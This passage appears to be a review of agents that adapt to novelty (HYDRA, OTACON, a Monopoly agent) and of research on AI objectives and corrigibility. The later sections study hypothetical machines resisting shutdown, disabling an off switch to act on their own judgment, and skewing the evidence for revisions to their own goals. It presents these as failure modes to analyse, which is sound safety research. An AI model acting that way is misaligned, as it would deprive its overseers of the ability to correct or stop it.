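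The formula uses the rents, positions and set sizes in the agent's record of the current game. For example, the agent halves a colour set's potential value for each property in the set that it doesn't own. If the evaluators enlarge a set from three properties to four, an agent that owns two of them divides by four instead of two, without having to relearn the game. The agent has to infer some other changes from experience. It detects loaded dice, for instance, by keeping a running estimate of how often each number comes up.

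Independent evaluators ran trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. They used three types of change from an earlier version of the hierarchy: new classes of object or action, changed attributes such as rents, and changed representations such as the order of properties on the board. The figures are percentages, and the best rival for detection and the best rival for wins may be different teams.

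| Change | Detected: agent | Detected: best rival | Won: agent | Won: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| New class, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| New class, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| New class, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
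| Representation, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent's largest relative advantage in detection was on easy representation changes, at 52 per cent against 3.3 per cent. It also won 17 percentage points more of those games than the best rival, but it had led by 13 points before anything changed, so most of that lead reflects greater skill at Monopoly.

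On hard new classes, the agent detected twice as many changes as the best rival but won far fewer games. It won 28.9 per cent of games, barely above the 25 per cent that four equal players would each win. A likely reason is that the agent's formula does not include new kinds of property or action, so the agent has nothing to update when it notices one. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not check this because the evaluators were still keeping the details secret.

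The opposite happened with hard representation changes. The agent detected only 32 per cent of them, yet it won more often than in normal games. Across all nine kinds of change, the correlation between its detection rate and the change in its win rate was only about 0.17. This is weak evidence about the value of detection, because the changes also differed in difficulty and some may have made the game easier. But Holder, Langley and colleagues came to a similar view from the whole programme. They concluded that performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that identifying the type of change did not significantly help agents adapt. Some agents coped because their method never relied on the detail that changed.

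### HYDRA repairs its planning model

HYDRA follows the sequence of detection, diagnosis and repair more closely. Stern, Piotrowski and colleagues (2022) introduced it as a design for agents that plan with an explicit model, and Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, present it as a general framework. A person writes the model in PDDL+, a planning language that can describe both separate actions and continuous motion. HYDRA uses the model to make a plan and predict the states it will pass through, then carries out the plan and compares the predictions $e_i$ with the observed states $o_i$:

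$$C=\sum_i\gamma^i\,\lVert o_i-e_i\rVert .$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight because prediction errors build up over time. If the inconsistency $C$ passes a threshold, HYDRA searches for changes to the model that reduce $C$.

Suppose the model contains a 1-kilogram cart and a motor that pushes it with a force of 2 newtons. Without friction, the cart should be 1, 4 and 9 metres from its starting point after one, two and three seconds. HYDRA observes 0.5, 2 and 4.5 metres instead. With $\gamma=0.9$, and with changes in steps of half a kilogram or half a newton, the search gives:

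| Model | Inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.4 |
| Motor pushes with 1.5 newtons | 2.7 |
| Cart weighs 1.5 kilograms | 1.8 |
| Motor pushes with 1 newton | 0 |
| Cart weighs 2 kilograms | 0 |

Either of the last two repairs makes the predictions accurate again, and each is two steps from the original model. The two repaired models predict the same motion whenever the motor pushes the cart, so HYDRA can plan well with the wrong one. The mistake would matter if something else pushed the cart, because a 2-kilogram cart would move half as fast as the weak-motor model predicts.

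On CartPole, Stern and colleagues found that HYDRA outperformed an off-the-shelf deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learner, for some kinds of novelty. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* that HYDRA dealt with one class of novelties very quickly, and that people could interpret its repairs. One would expect this when the model already names the quantity that changed, because HYDRA then has to correct only a number or two, while the network has to adjust many unlabelled weights. The comparison therefore measures the value of having a good hand-written model as well as of repairing it.

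### The same method in a military simulation

Removing the repair step from the same agent gives a cleaner comparison. In 2024, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, did this in a simulator where aircraft have to destroy a ground target and avoid missiles. Each campaign had 20 battles, and a change began in one of them at random. In the more realistic of two simulators, the percentages of battles in which the aircraft destroyed the target were:

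| Change | Before: no repair | Before: HYDRA | After: no repair | After: HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer enemy missile range | 100 | 78 | 0 | 9 |
| Tougher target | 100 | 83 | 0 | 64 |
| Severe weather | 100 | 100 | 0 | 71 |

Repair clearly helped with tougher targets and bad weather. It did little to improve mission success when the missiles had a longer range, although aircraft survival rose from 0 to 64 per cent. When a protected site appeared close to the target, the right response was to abort. The agent without repair kept destroying the site, while HYDRA did so in only 5 per cent of battles. But the agent learned about the site from a news report after the battle, so it did not have to detect the change from its own predictions.

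HYDRA also did worse before two of the changes, with success rates of 78 and 83 per cent. The shortfalls from 100 per cent equal its false alarm rates, so each false alarm probably made the mission fail. When the change is to tougher targets, a fleet that counts only targets destroyed would benefit from HYDRA if more than about 21 per cent of its battles took place after the change. If such changes were rare and engineers could update the model soon afterwards, the fleet would do better without HYDRA.

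In the simpler simulator, HYDRA took between 6.5 and 74 seconds to find repairs, and some of them were wrong. When enemy aircraft patrolled a new area or a more advanced enemy aircraft appeared, HYDRA often inferred that the missiles on the ground had a longer range. It then flew a wider route, which happened to avoid the enemy aircraft too. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent adapted because of a misclassification. Such a repair would fail if the enemy aircraft moved to the new route.

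The confusion arose partly because the researchers compared only the final states. Events in this simulator do not happen at fixed steps, so the agent could not match its predictions to observations during the battle. A missile and an enemy aircraft can both result in a lost aircraft and an intact target at the end.

The researchers also chose by hand what HYDRA could repair: weather zones, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, missile ranges and the target's resistance to damage. A repair can change these values only in fixed steps. HYDRA revises its model automatically, but it has to explain any other change in the world as one of these five. Chao and colleagues want future versions to make more expressive changes and to adapt during a mission instead of after it.

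### Retraining in a smart home

OTACON adapts without identifying what changed. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues tested it on a classifier that uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognise 11 activities, such as cooking or sleeping. Recognising activities can help carers monitor an older person's health.

OTACON first fits a Bayesian nonparametric model to normal sensor data. Such a model does not fix the number of categories in advance. In the standard version of the process it uses, the chance that observation $n+1$ belongs to a new category is $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1$, this chance is 1 per cent after 99 observations.

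OTACON then calculates the surprisal, $-\log p(x)$, of each new reading $x$. A reading with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A change-point detector looks for a lasting shift in these values and estimates when the shift began. If the classifier's performance has also fallen, OTACON gradually replaces the old training data with data from after the change and retrains the classifier.

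The evaluators ran 90 trials for each type of novelty. Each trial lasted 200 simulated days, with the change between days 30 and 50. The results were:

| Change | Correctly detected (%) | Delay (days) | PTI, first tenth | PTI, last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors | 17 | 103 | 0.505 | 0.506 |
| Habits shift over time | 94 | 13.5 | 0.512 | 0.543 |
| A different resident's behaviour | 90 | 6.5 | 0.520 | 0.615 |
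| Sensors off in one room | 17 | 95 | 0.507 | 0.509 |
| Visitors | 91 | 0.9 | 0.576 | 0.608 |
| Cold sets off motion sensors | 57 | 36.5 | 0.499 | 0.540 |
| Resident pretends to go out | 87 | 18.7 | 0.507 | 0.556 |
| Daily activities speed up | 22 | 48 | 0.511 | 0.517 |

OTACON rarely detected extra or missing sensors, but these changes hardly affected its accuracy. For five of the other changes, PTI rose clearly between the start and the end, so the agent adapted to them. The highest final PTI, 0.615, corresponds to an accuracy about 60 per cent higher than the baseline's. Holder, Eaves and colleagues note that changes that are harder to adapt to tend to be easier to detect, because performance falls more sharply. The Monopoly agent's results on new classes follow this pattern.

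The main baseline never retrains, so beating it shows only that retraining helps. To find the best achievable result, the researchers gave another classifier feedback from the start and retrained it every day, whether or not anything had changed. OTACON roughly matched it overall, doing slightly worse on three changes and better on one. In these tests, detecting the change added little accuracy when feedback was plentiful, but it reduced the amount of feedback needed, because OTACON received correct answers only after it raised an alarm.

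As a detector, OTACON compared well with two standard methods. One detects change from a rise in the classifier's errors. Even after tuning, it raised a false alarm in at least 76 per cent of trials for every type of change. The other tests whether individual features of the data have shifted. It did better than OTACON when cold set off the motion sensors, correctly detecting 90 per cent of changes against OTACON's 57 per cent, with slightly fewer false alarms. That change affects all the motion sensors at once, which suits a test that looks for shifts in many features. For most other changes, this method raised far more false alarms than OTACON.

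Retraining cannot supply information missing from the classifier's inputs. When visitors arrived, OTACON detected them within a day, but its accuracy stayed about 8 per cent below the baseline's earlier level because the classifier has no variable for who is moving around. The researchers suggest that OTACON could change the structure of the model by proposing a hidden variable when its performance stops improving, but they have not built this. The trials used partly synthetic data because the real recordings were too short.

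### Hidden changes from a known list

In SAIL-ON, ten teams built agents and six separate teams ran evaluations, which makes these results more credible than tests in which developers choose their own surprises. OTACON's developers learned what the smart-home changes were only after the tests. Holder, Langley and colleagues point out that this secrecy also makes it hard for outside reviewers to verify results, because they cannot see the changes.

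The surprises were still limited. Agent builders knew that a change would come and that it would last, and they knew from the hierarchy what types to expect. OTACON's team invented practice novelties to decide how often the agent should retrain. Each trial had exactly one change, whereas a real system may run for years without a major change or meet several at once.

Comparing whole agents also reveals little about why one copes better than another. Langley argued in 2019 that whether one complete system outperforms another is among the least informative things researchers can test. He wanted them to vary the parts of an agent and the kinds of change, and predicted that agents would recover more easily from new categories and attributes than from new interactions or abilities. The published trials do not settle whether he was right. Evaluators label changes easy, medium or hard, but nobody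 has a reliable way to measure difficulty in advance, so a hard change in Monopoly may not be comparable with a hard one in a smart home.

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tests how agents adapt to changes in Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The researchers applied eight novelties to each of five physical situations, such as rolling, falling and sliding. They paired each altered task with a normal one that needs a different solution, so an agent that repeats its old shot fails. The test mainly measures adaptation, because detecting a change is trivial when the agent only has to notice that its usual solution no longer works.

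Gamage and colleagues tested a group of human players and 11 agents, three of which were designed to adapt. Some agents that played the normal tasks well did much worse after a change. The people did far better than the agents, and the agents that could adapt usually took longer than the people did.

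## Treating the objective as uncertain

Most of these agents revised their models of the world but kept their objectives fixed. Stuart Russell argues that a machine should treat its objective as unknown too, because one that is certain of its objective has no reason to accept correction.

Suppose a delivery robot's only objective is to deliver as many parcels as possible by noon. A worker notices it crushing flower beds and reaches for its off switch. The robot can't deliver parcels once it is off, so if it can predict the effects of its actions, it has a reason to keep away from the worker, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

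A penalty for crushed flowers would fix this fault, but designers cannot list every fault in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally models this limit by assuming that the true reward is too complex to write down, so the agent optimises an approximation.

Russell would instead have the machine aim to do what people want while uncertain what that is. It would learn from what people do. He told Maggie Jackson (2024), in the magazine *Skeptic*, that he expects the uncertainty to be permanent, partly because people's aims are not fixed.

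If a machine is uncertain about its reward but can never learn more about it, its best policy is to act as if it were certain of the average of the possible rewards. Its behaviour changes when it also treats human actions as evidence about the reward. The worker's hand on the switch is then evidence that the robot's current plan is worse than doing nothing, which gives the robot a reason to allow the shutdown without a separate rule that tells it to obey.

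### Reading a written reward as evidence

Designers still have to write a reward to train a robot. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that written reward as evidence about the intended one, valid in the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote for each type of terrain, $\tilde M$ the training maps, and $w$ a candidate for the weights she intended. The robot's posterior is

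$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$\tilde\phi$ is the average amount of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows the written reward on the training maps. The exponent is large when that behaviour scores well under $w$. $\beta$ reflects how good Alice is at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, which corrects for candidate values of $w$ that score all behaviour highly.

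The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward Alice could have written, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns nothing about lava from the reward, even if the reward lists lava as harmless.

The robot must also plan cautiously. Suppose a lava square could be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and crossing it saves 3 points of travel. The average gain is 3, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights $w_i$ from the posterior and choose the route $\xi$ that does best in the worst case:

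$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\min_i\, w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

In the worst case, crossing is worth −7, so the robot goes round. It would also avoid something unfamiliar but good, such as a pot of gold. Rewards are only relative, so the worst case depends on the baseline the robot compares them with. Average behaviour on the training maps worked best as the baseline.

In simulations where 5 per cent of each test map was lava, this robot avoided lava more often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the labels were not a simple weighted sum of the raw numbers. The researchers acknowledge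 that the method needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues use a simple game to study whether a machine will accept correction. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and let a person veto it. Switching off is worth 0 to the person.

Suppose the machine gives an action a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −8. Acting at once is worth $0.6\times10-0.4\times8=2.8$ on average. An informed person allows the action if it is good and vetoes it if it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$. If $U$ is the action's value, the gain from waiting over the best alternative is

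$$\Delta=\min\big\{\,\mathbb E[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\;\mathbb E[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}.$$

The first term, here 6, compares waiting with switching off, and the second, here 3.2, compares it with acting. The gain is therefore 3.2, but it shrinks as the machine becomes confident that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting | Human error rate at which the gain disappears |
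|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The last column assumes that the person misjudges good and bad actions equally often. Once the machine is certain, acting at once is the better choice if there is any risk of human error or any loss from delay.

The gain depends on the machine's beliefs, whether or not they are true. If it is certain that an action is worth +10 and the true value is −8, a veto would save the person 8 points, but the machine still calculates a gain of zero.

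For a machine whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\dot\pi]-|\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $\dot\pi$ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's true value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrides the machine's best guess. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if overrides were as random as lightning. It can outweigh the first for good reason. A self-driving car that takes a toddler to nursery should not let the toddler switch it off.

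Designers cannot solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which actions to propose. In the researchers' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced the machine's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Assistance games

An assistance game extends the single decision to a whole task. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the state $s$ and both their actions. Only the person knows the parameter $\theta$, which defines the goal. The machine can earn more reward by inferring $\theta$ from the person's actions.

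*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments used fewer than 20. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. The AssistanceZero method separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a planner uses those predictions to search for useful moves.

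When helping a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated a human helper built about 3 per cent and cut the person's actions only to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. When players broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them.

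These results show that a machine can find a person's goal among an enormous number of candidates. But every goal was an arrangement of blocks that the assistant could represent, so the experiment did not test what happens when the true goal is one the assistant cannot represent. A player who wanted to build the roof herself, for example, had a goal that no arrangement of blocks could express. The experiment also did not test shutdown.

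Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with chat messages as the actions and a hidden task description as the goal. The model would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Their average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best joint strategy's. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

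### When every hypothesis about the objective is wrong

The main criticism of Russell's approach is that the machine's uncertainty still covers only a fixed hypothesis class. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small programming error can then remove the incentive to defer. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.)

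In his example, a risky action is worth $2-52\theta$ to the person, and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, but the machine starts with a probability of one half for each. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers typed a plus sign by mistake, which would make the machine calculate $2+52\theta$ instead. With that mistake, it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it and ignores an order to shut down.

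The sign error and $\theta=1$ occur together 5 per cent of the time, and the person then loses 50 points. This lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever instructions the person gives.

The off-switch result does not apply here, because it assumes the machine assigns the right probabilities to the person's possible objectives. Carey's machine is uncertain about $\theta$, but all its hypotheses favour the same action, so it assigns no value to a veto. More evidence might not help, since a posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that best fits the evidence, even when all the hypotheses are wrong.

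One possible remedy is to test for misfit. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm lowered its confidence when no objective in its class could explain a person's push. Carey considers a similar proposal in which a machine obeys for a trial period and checks how well it predicts the person's instructions. If it predicts them badly, it obeys from then on. The check fails if the machine's model treats two different actions as one, because the machine may then predict every instruction correctly and still carry out the wrong action each time. If shutting down is the action it never carries out, the person can no longer switch it off.

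Carey also tries wiring the machine to obey shutdown orders directly. The person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown if the machine disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route where the switch does not work, it will take that route. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed machine switch itself off. A reward that exactly compensates the machine for shutting down fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

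Carey concludes that designers need a small shutdown module whose code they can verify, and a machine with no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also looks beyond uncertainty. It considers five standard conditions for accepting correction and argues that no single reward can satisfy them all in every problem with an off switch and a way to tamper with rewards. It proposes ranking separate safety rewards above the task reward. Designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly, though this may be easier than specifying everything people want.

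### Fully updated deference

A second criticism applies even if the programmers make no such error. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute MIRI, points out that a machine could learn from people first and then stop deferring to them.

In the off-switch example, suppose the machine can disable the switch, find out for certain whether the action is good, and act only if it is. This is worth 6, the same as allowing a veto. But if the person misjudges 5 per cent of actions, allowing a veto is worth only 5.54, so the machine does better by learning the answer and deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves this possibility out, since the off switch is its only source of information about the objective. A machine that expects to learn all it needs later also has a reason to resist shutdown now.

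This would be harmless if the machine eventually learned the true objective. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that cannot learn it, because every hypothesis it considers is that people want a universe full of paperclips, and the hypotheses differ only about the colour. The machine asks people for their favourite colour, then makes paperclips despite their protests.

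In an exchange with Yudkowsky in the same article, Russell replies that a machine could become certain of such an objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would remain uncertain, act cautiously and ask permission. He adds that small errors are tolerable, because if an objective is 0.1 per cent off, people still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had. Yudkowsky answers that the machine does not have to become certain. He says it stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, then acts on the average of its remaining hypotheses, which may be far from what people value.

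Russell's reply depends on a prior broad enough to include the true objective or something very close to it. Carey considers reasoning over every possible world and set of values intractable, so a real system would need shortcuts, each of which could introduce errors. A small programming mistake can also cause a large loss of value, as in Carey's example, where one wrong sign turns −50 into +54. But Yudkowsky offers no proof that every learning rule people can now state would end in disaster. The exchange does not settle how likely a machine is to reach a wrong view of human wishes that people cannot correct. Russell's argument weakens as the machine learns more from people and becomes confident.

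### Learning without an external objective

A more radical proposal, *Learning Beyond Optimization* (Ran, 2026), drops the external objective altogether. It suggests that a system without a goal could recognise that something is wrong by monitoring its own internal activity.

Ran simulates a small network whose state changes quickly and whose connections change slowly. At each step, the network computes a "badness" score $B$ between 0 and 1. The score is high when activity is unusually sluggish and has not formed a stable pattern. A stress variable $Z$ averages this score over time:

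$$Z_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)Z_t+\lambda B_t.$$

When stress passes a threshold, the network changes its connections for a limited period. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01, the threshold is 0.5 and stress starts at zero. Ten steps with the worst possible score raise stress to only 0.10, but 69 such steps in a row trigger a change. Like the CUSUM rule for prediction errors, this method responds only to lasting trouble.

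During a change, the connections move towards the correlations in the network's recent activity. Changing them adds to stress, and the network stops the change early if stress does not fall enough. In the simulation, stress repeatedly built up, peaked around the start of a change, and declined over hundreds of steps. The connections stayed stable between changes. When Ran let the connections change all the time, they drifted continuously, but the network did not break down.

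This is weak evidence that the method produces useful learning. The network had no task, data or outside world, so the simulation could not show that the network's changes improved anything except its own stress score. The contrast with continuous change is also partly built in, because the network could change only in episodes. Nor would a healthy score show that a system is right, since the delivery robot that returns to a missing bridge every morning could have lively, well-organised internal activity.

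### Is a revision rule another fixed objective?

Sceptics can object that a rule for revising an objective is itself a fixed objective. Ran similarly objects that earlier methods that replace an external task with an internal score, such as prediction error, still optimise a score. This objection partly applies to his own network, because he chose the badness score, the threshold and the rule for changing connections, and the network cannot revise them.

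But a system can follow a fixed rule without maximising a quantity. Ran's network moves towards its recent patterns of activity and checks whether stress falls, rather than searching for the connections with the lowest stress. *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics* (2026) argues more generally about systems with fixed rules whose internal dynamics determine when they leave a stable way of operating. Without random jumps or outside intervention, it argues, such behaviour cannot in general amount to steady progress on one score. For example, if a system returns to an earlier state, its score must return to its earlier value, so the score cannot have risen at every step.

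The objection is therefore right that something stays fixed, but the fixed part need not be an objective. Whether people can correct it matters more for safety. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a machine would resist changes to its rule for learning objectives, just as it would resist changes to a fixed objective. Ran's network would not resist, because it does not plan ahead, but a more capable system built on the same principle might.

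### Goal drift, and who adopts a revision

A system that can revise its own goals may move away from what its owner intended. Ran leaves open when his method produces stable structure and when it leads to "drift or collapse". Even stable behaviour can be far from what the owner wants, because the stress score does not take the owner's wishes into account.

Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to change its speed limit near a school by up to 1 per cent at a time, and each time it finds a reason to raise the limit by the full 1 per cent. After 100 revisions, a limit of 5 kilometres an hour has become 13.5. A check that compares each new limit only with the previous one would pass every change, so designers also need to compare each new limit with the original.

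The robot might also influence the evidence for its revisions. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observes that an agent that updates its values is selecting its future values. A robot that currently values speed has a reason not to ask the school's opinion if it expects to be told to slow down.

Designers can reduce both risks by letting the system propose revisions but leaving people to decide whether to adopt them. If residents complain about early deliveries, the robot can propose a rule against deliveries before seven o'clock and attach the complaints, and the company then decides whether to adopt it. Inverse reward design suits this arrangement, and Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

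Asking for approval has the same weakness as the off-switch game. If the robot is certain that its revision is right, it has no reason to wait for a decision. The company therefore needs a barrier that does not depend on the robot's beliefs, such as storing the objective where the robot can read it but not change it. The company could still approve a bad revision if the robot selected misleading evidence, so someone should also check the evidence independently.

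Approval takes time, and some revisions are urgent. The company could let the robot adopt temporary restrictions at once but require approval for anything that gives it more freedom. The robot could then stop early deliveries the same day, but it would need permission to drive faster. The restrictions should expire unless the company renews them, because otherwise they could accumulate until the robot delivers nothing.

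## Extending a goal when the concepts behind it break down

Even an objective that people have approved can become ambiguous once the model behind it improves. Suppose the delivery company rewards its robot for each parcel delivered. On the streets where the robot trained, customers soon picked up every parcel it left on their doorsteps, so its model needed only one feature, "delivered". The company then sends the robot to blocks of flats, where thieves take some of the parcels it leaves in the lobby. A better model has two features, "left at the address" and "in the customer's hands", and the old objective does not determine which one earns the reward.

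The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong named this problem "model splintering" in 2020. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes it as what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down.

One of his examples comes from the physics of gases. For one mole of gas in a one-litre tank at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 24.9 bar, whatever the gas is. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. Predicting the pressure now requires knowing which gas is in the tank. An objective stated as a pressure can stay the same, because pressure means the same in both models, but "Keep the room full of gas at normal pressure" has to be restated, because the new model distinguishes air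 from pure nitrogen, which would suffocate anyone inside.

Armstrong's other example is honour, which people in many societies took for a single thing. It has since split into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, readiness to take revenge and more. He asks how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour. He thinks giving Homer our concepts instead would not solve the problem, because he expects ours, including happiness, to split too.

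Armstrong also gives a formal version. A more detailed model comes with a map $q$ that turns each of its situations $e^*$ into the old description by dropping the extra detail. A new reward $R^*$ is compatible with the old reward $R$ if, in the situations the old model covered,

$$R^*(e^*)=R\big(q(e^*)\big).$$

For the robot, let $a=1$ if a parcel is at the address and $h=1$ if the customer has it. In training both were always 1, so the reward $\alpha a+(1-\alpha)h$ was one point per parcel whatever the value of $\alpha$. If someone steals a parcel from the lobby, the reward is $\alpha$, which could be a full point or nothing. A goal has splintered when simple, natural rewards that agree on the old situations disagree on the new ones. Armstrong defines "simple" and "natural" only loosely, but he needs them because a strange enough reward can always disagree, such as one that counts parcels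 until next March and then subtracts them.

A system should look for this disagreement by going back to the original training data, because comparing each model only with the previous one can hide it. Suppose the robot first works in the flats with a model that records only whether a parcel is at the address, and carries its goal over as "leave parcels at the address". When it later learns to record who has the parcel, that goal still seems unambiguous, even though "get parcels into customers' hands" fits the original training data just as well.

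### Unstated preferences and undefined ones

If the robot asks the company about stolen parcels, a manager will say at once that they don't count. The company already had a preference, and the objective left it out. More feedback solves this kind of problem.

Feedback is not enough when people have no settled preference to report. Armstrong asks whether someone without continuous experience or a sense of identity could be happy, and argues that the question has no answer yet, so people will have to choose one. In the interview he says much the same about how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but adds that hardly anyone's answer leads to a world without art or a world without people. A system could therefore rule out some outcomes even when the exact preference is undefined.

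The AI system would still need to know which kind of case it faces. One sign is whether people's answers stay the same when a question is reworded. Armstrong remarks that a storyteller can make almost any behaviour look fair by choosing how to present it. If rewording reverses the answers, averaging more of them would create a preference that nobody held.

Armstrong takes some encouragement from history. The American founders wrote that all men are created equal, and he sees a fairly straight line from there to votes for women. The example is a little too convenient, because we judge that extension by values it helped to form. On AXRP, he also admits that what counts as extending a concept "well" depends on values that themselves need extending. He does not claim to have proved that the process must succeed or that it must fail, and he thinks this is mainly a question for experiment.

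### Generating rival goals

Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation as a remedy. The system generates several goals that fit its training data and finds new situations where those goals conflict. It can then look for more evidence, ask a person, or act in a way that is acceptable under all the goals.

The new situations also help determine which goals are worth considering. Armstrong describes a classifier that learns from images of a zero above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of either digit would also work as a feature. Once the classifier sees images of a zero above a one, even without labels, the split between top and bottom matters most. If the images instead recombined the left and right halves of digits, different features would matter.

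When the system cannot ask, it can combine the candidate goals cautiously. Armstrong suggests adding their logarithms. Suppose an AI that learned from videos of happy people cannot tell whether its goal is happy people or happy videos. It has 100 units of resources, and each unit can make one person happy or produce ten videos. If it adds the scores, it makes 1,000 videos and makes nobody happy. If it adds their logarithms, it spends half its resources on each goal and gets 50 happy people and 500 videos. This wastes half the resources whichever goal is right, but like the worst-case planning in inverse reward design, it avoids the worst result.

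The cautious combination fails when the candidates are opposites, because no compromise suits both. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined one reading of his wishes in which he always wants a high bank balance, and another in which he wants a low one after some arbitrary date. Armstrong replied that the combination is "more a placeholder than a full method", and that a system should ignore sudden reversals unless something in a person's behaviour suggests them.

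However, real exceptions can also look arbitrary. One critic of Armstrong's proposal imagined a factory that keeps one of each product in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot that extends its goal in the most natural way would take the products out of the case and sort them.

### Classifiers that learn to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, automate much of this process for classification. Suppose every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can then score perfectly by looking at the animal or at the background. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head $f_i$ makes predictions $\hat y_i$, and the training minimises

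$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is each head's error on the labelled photographs. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on unlabelled photographs from the new conditions. The third stops a head from giving every new photograph the same label.

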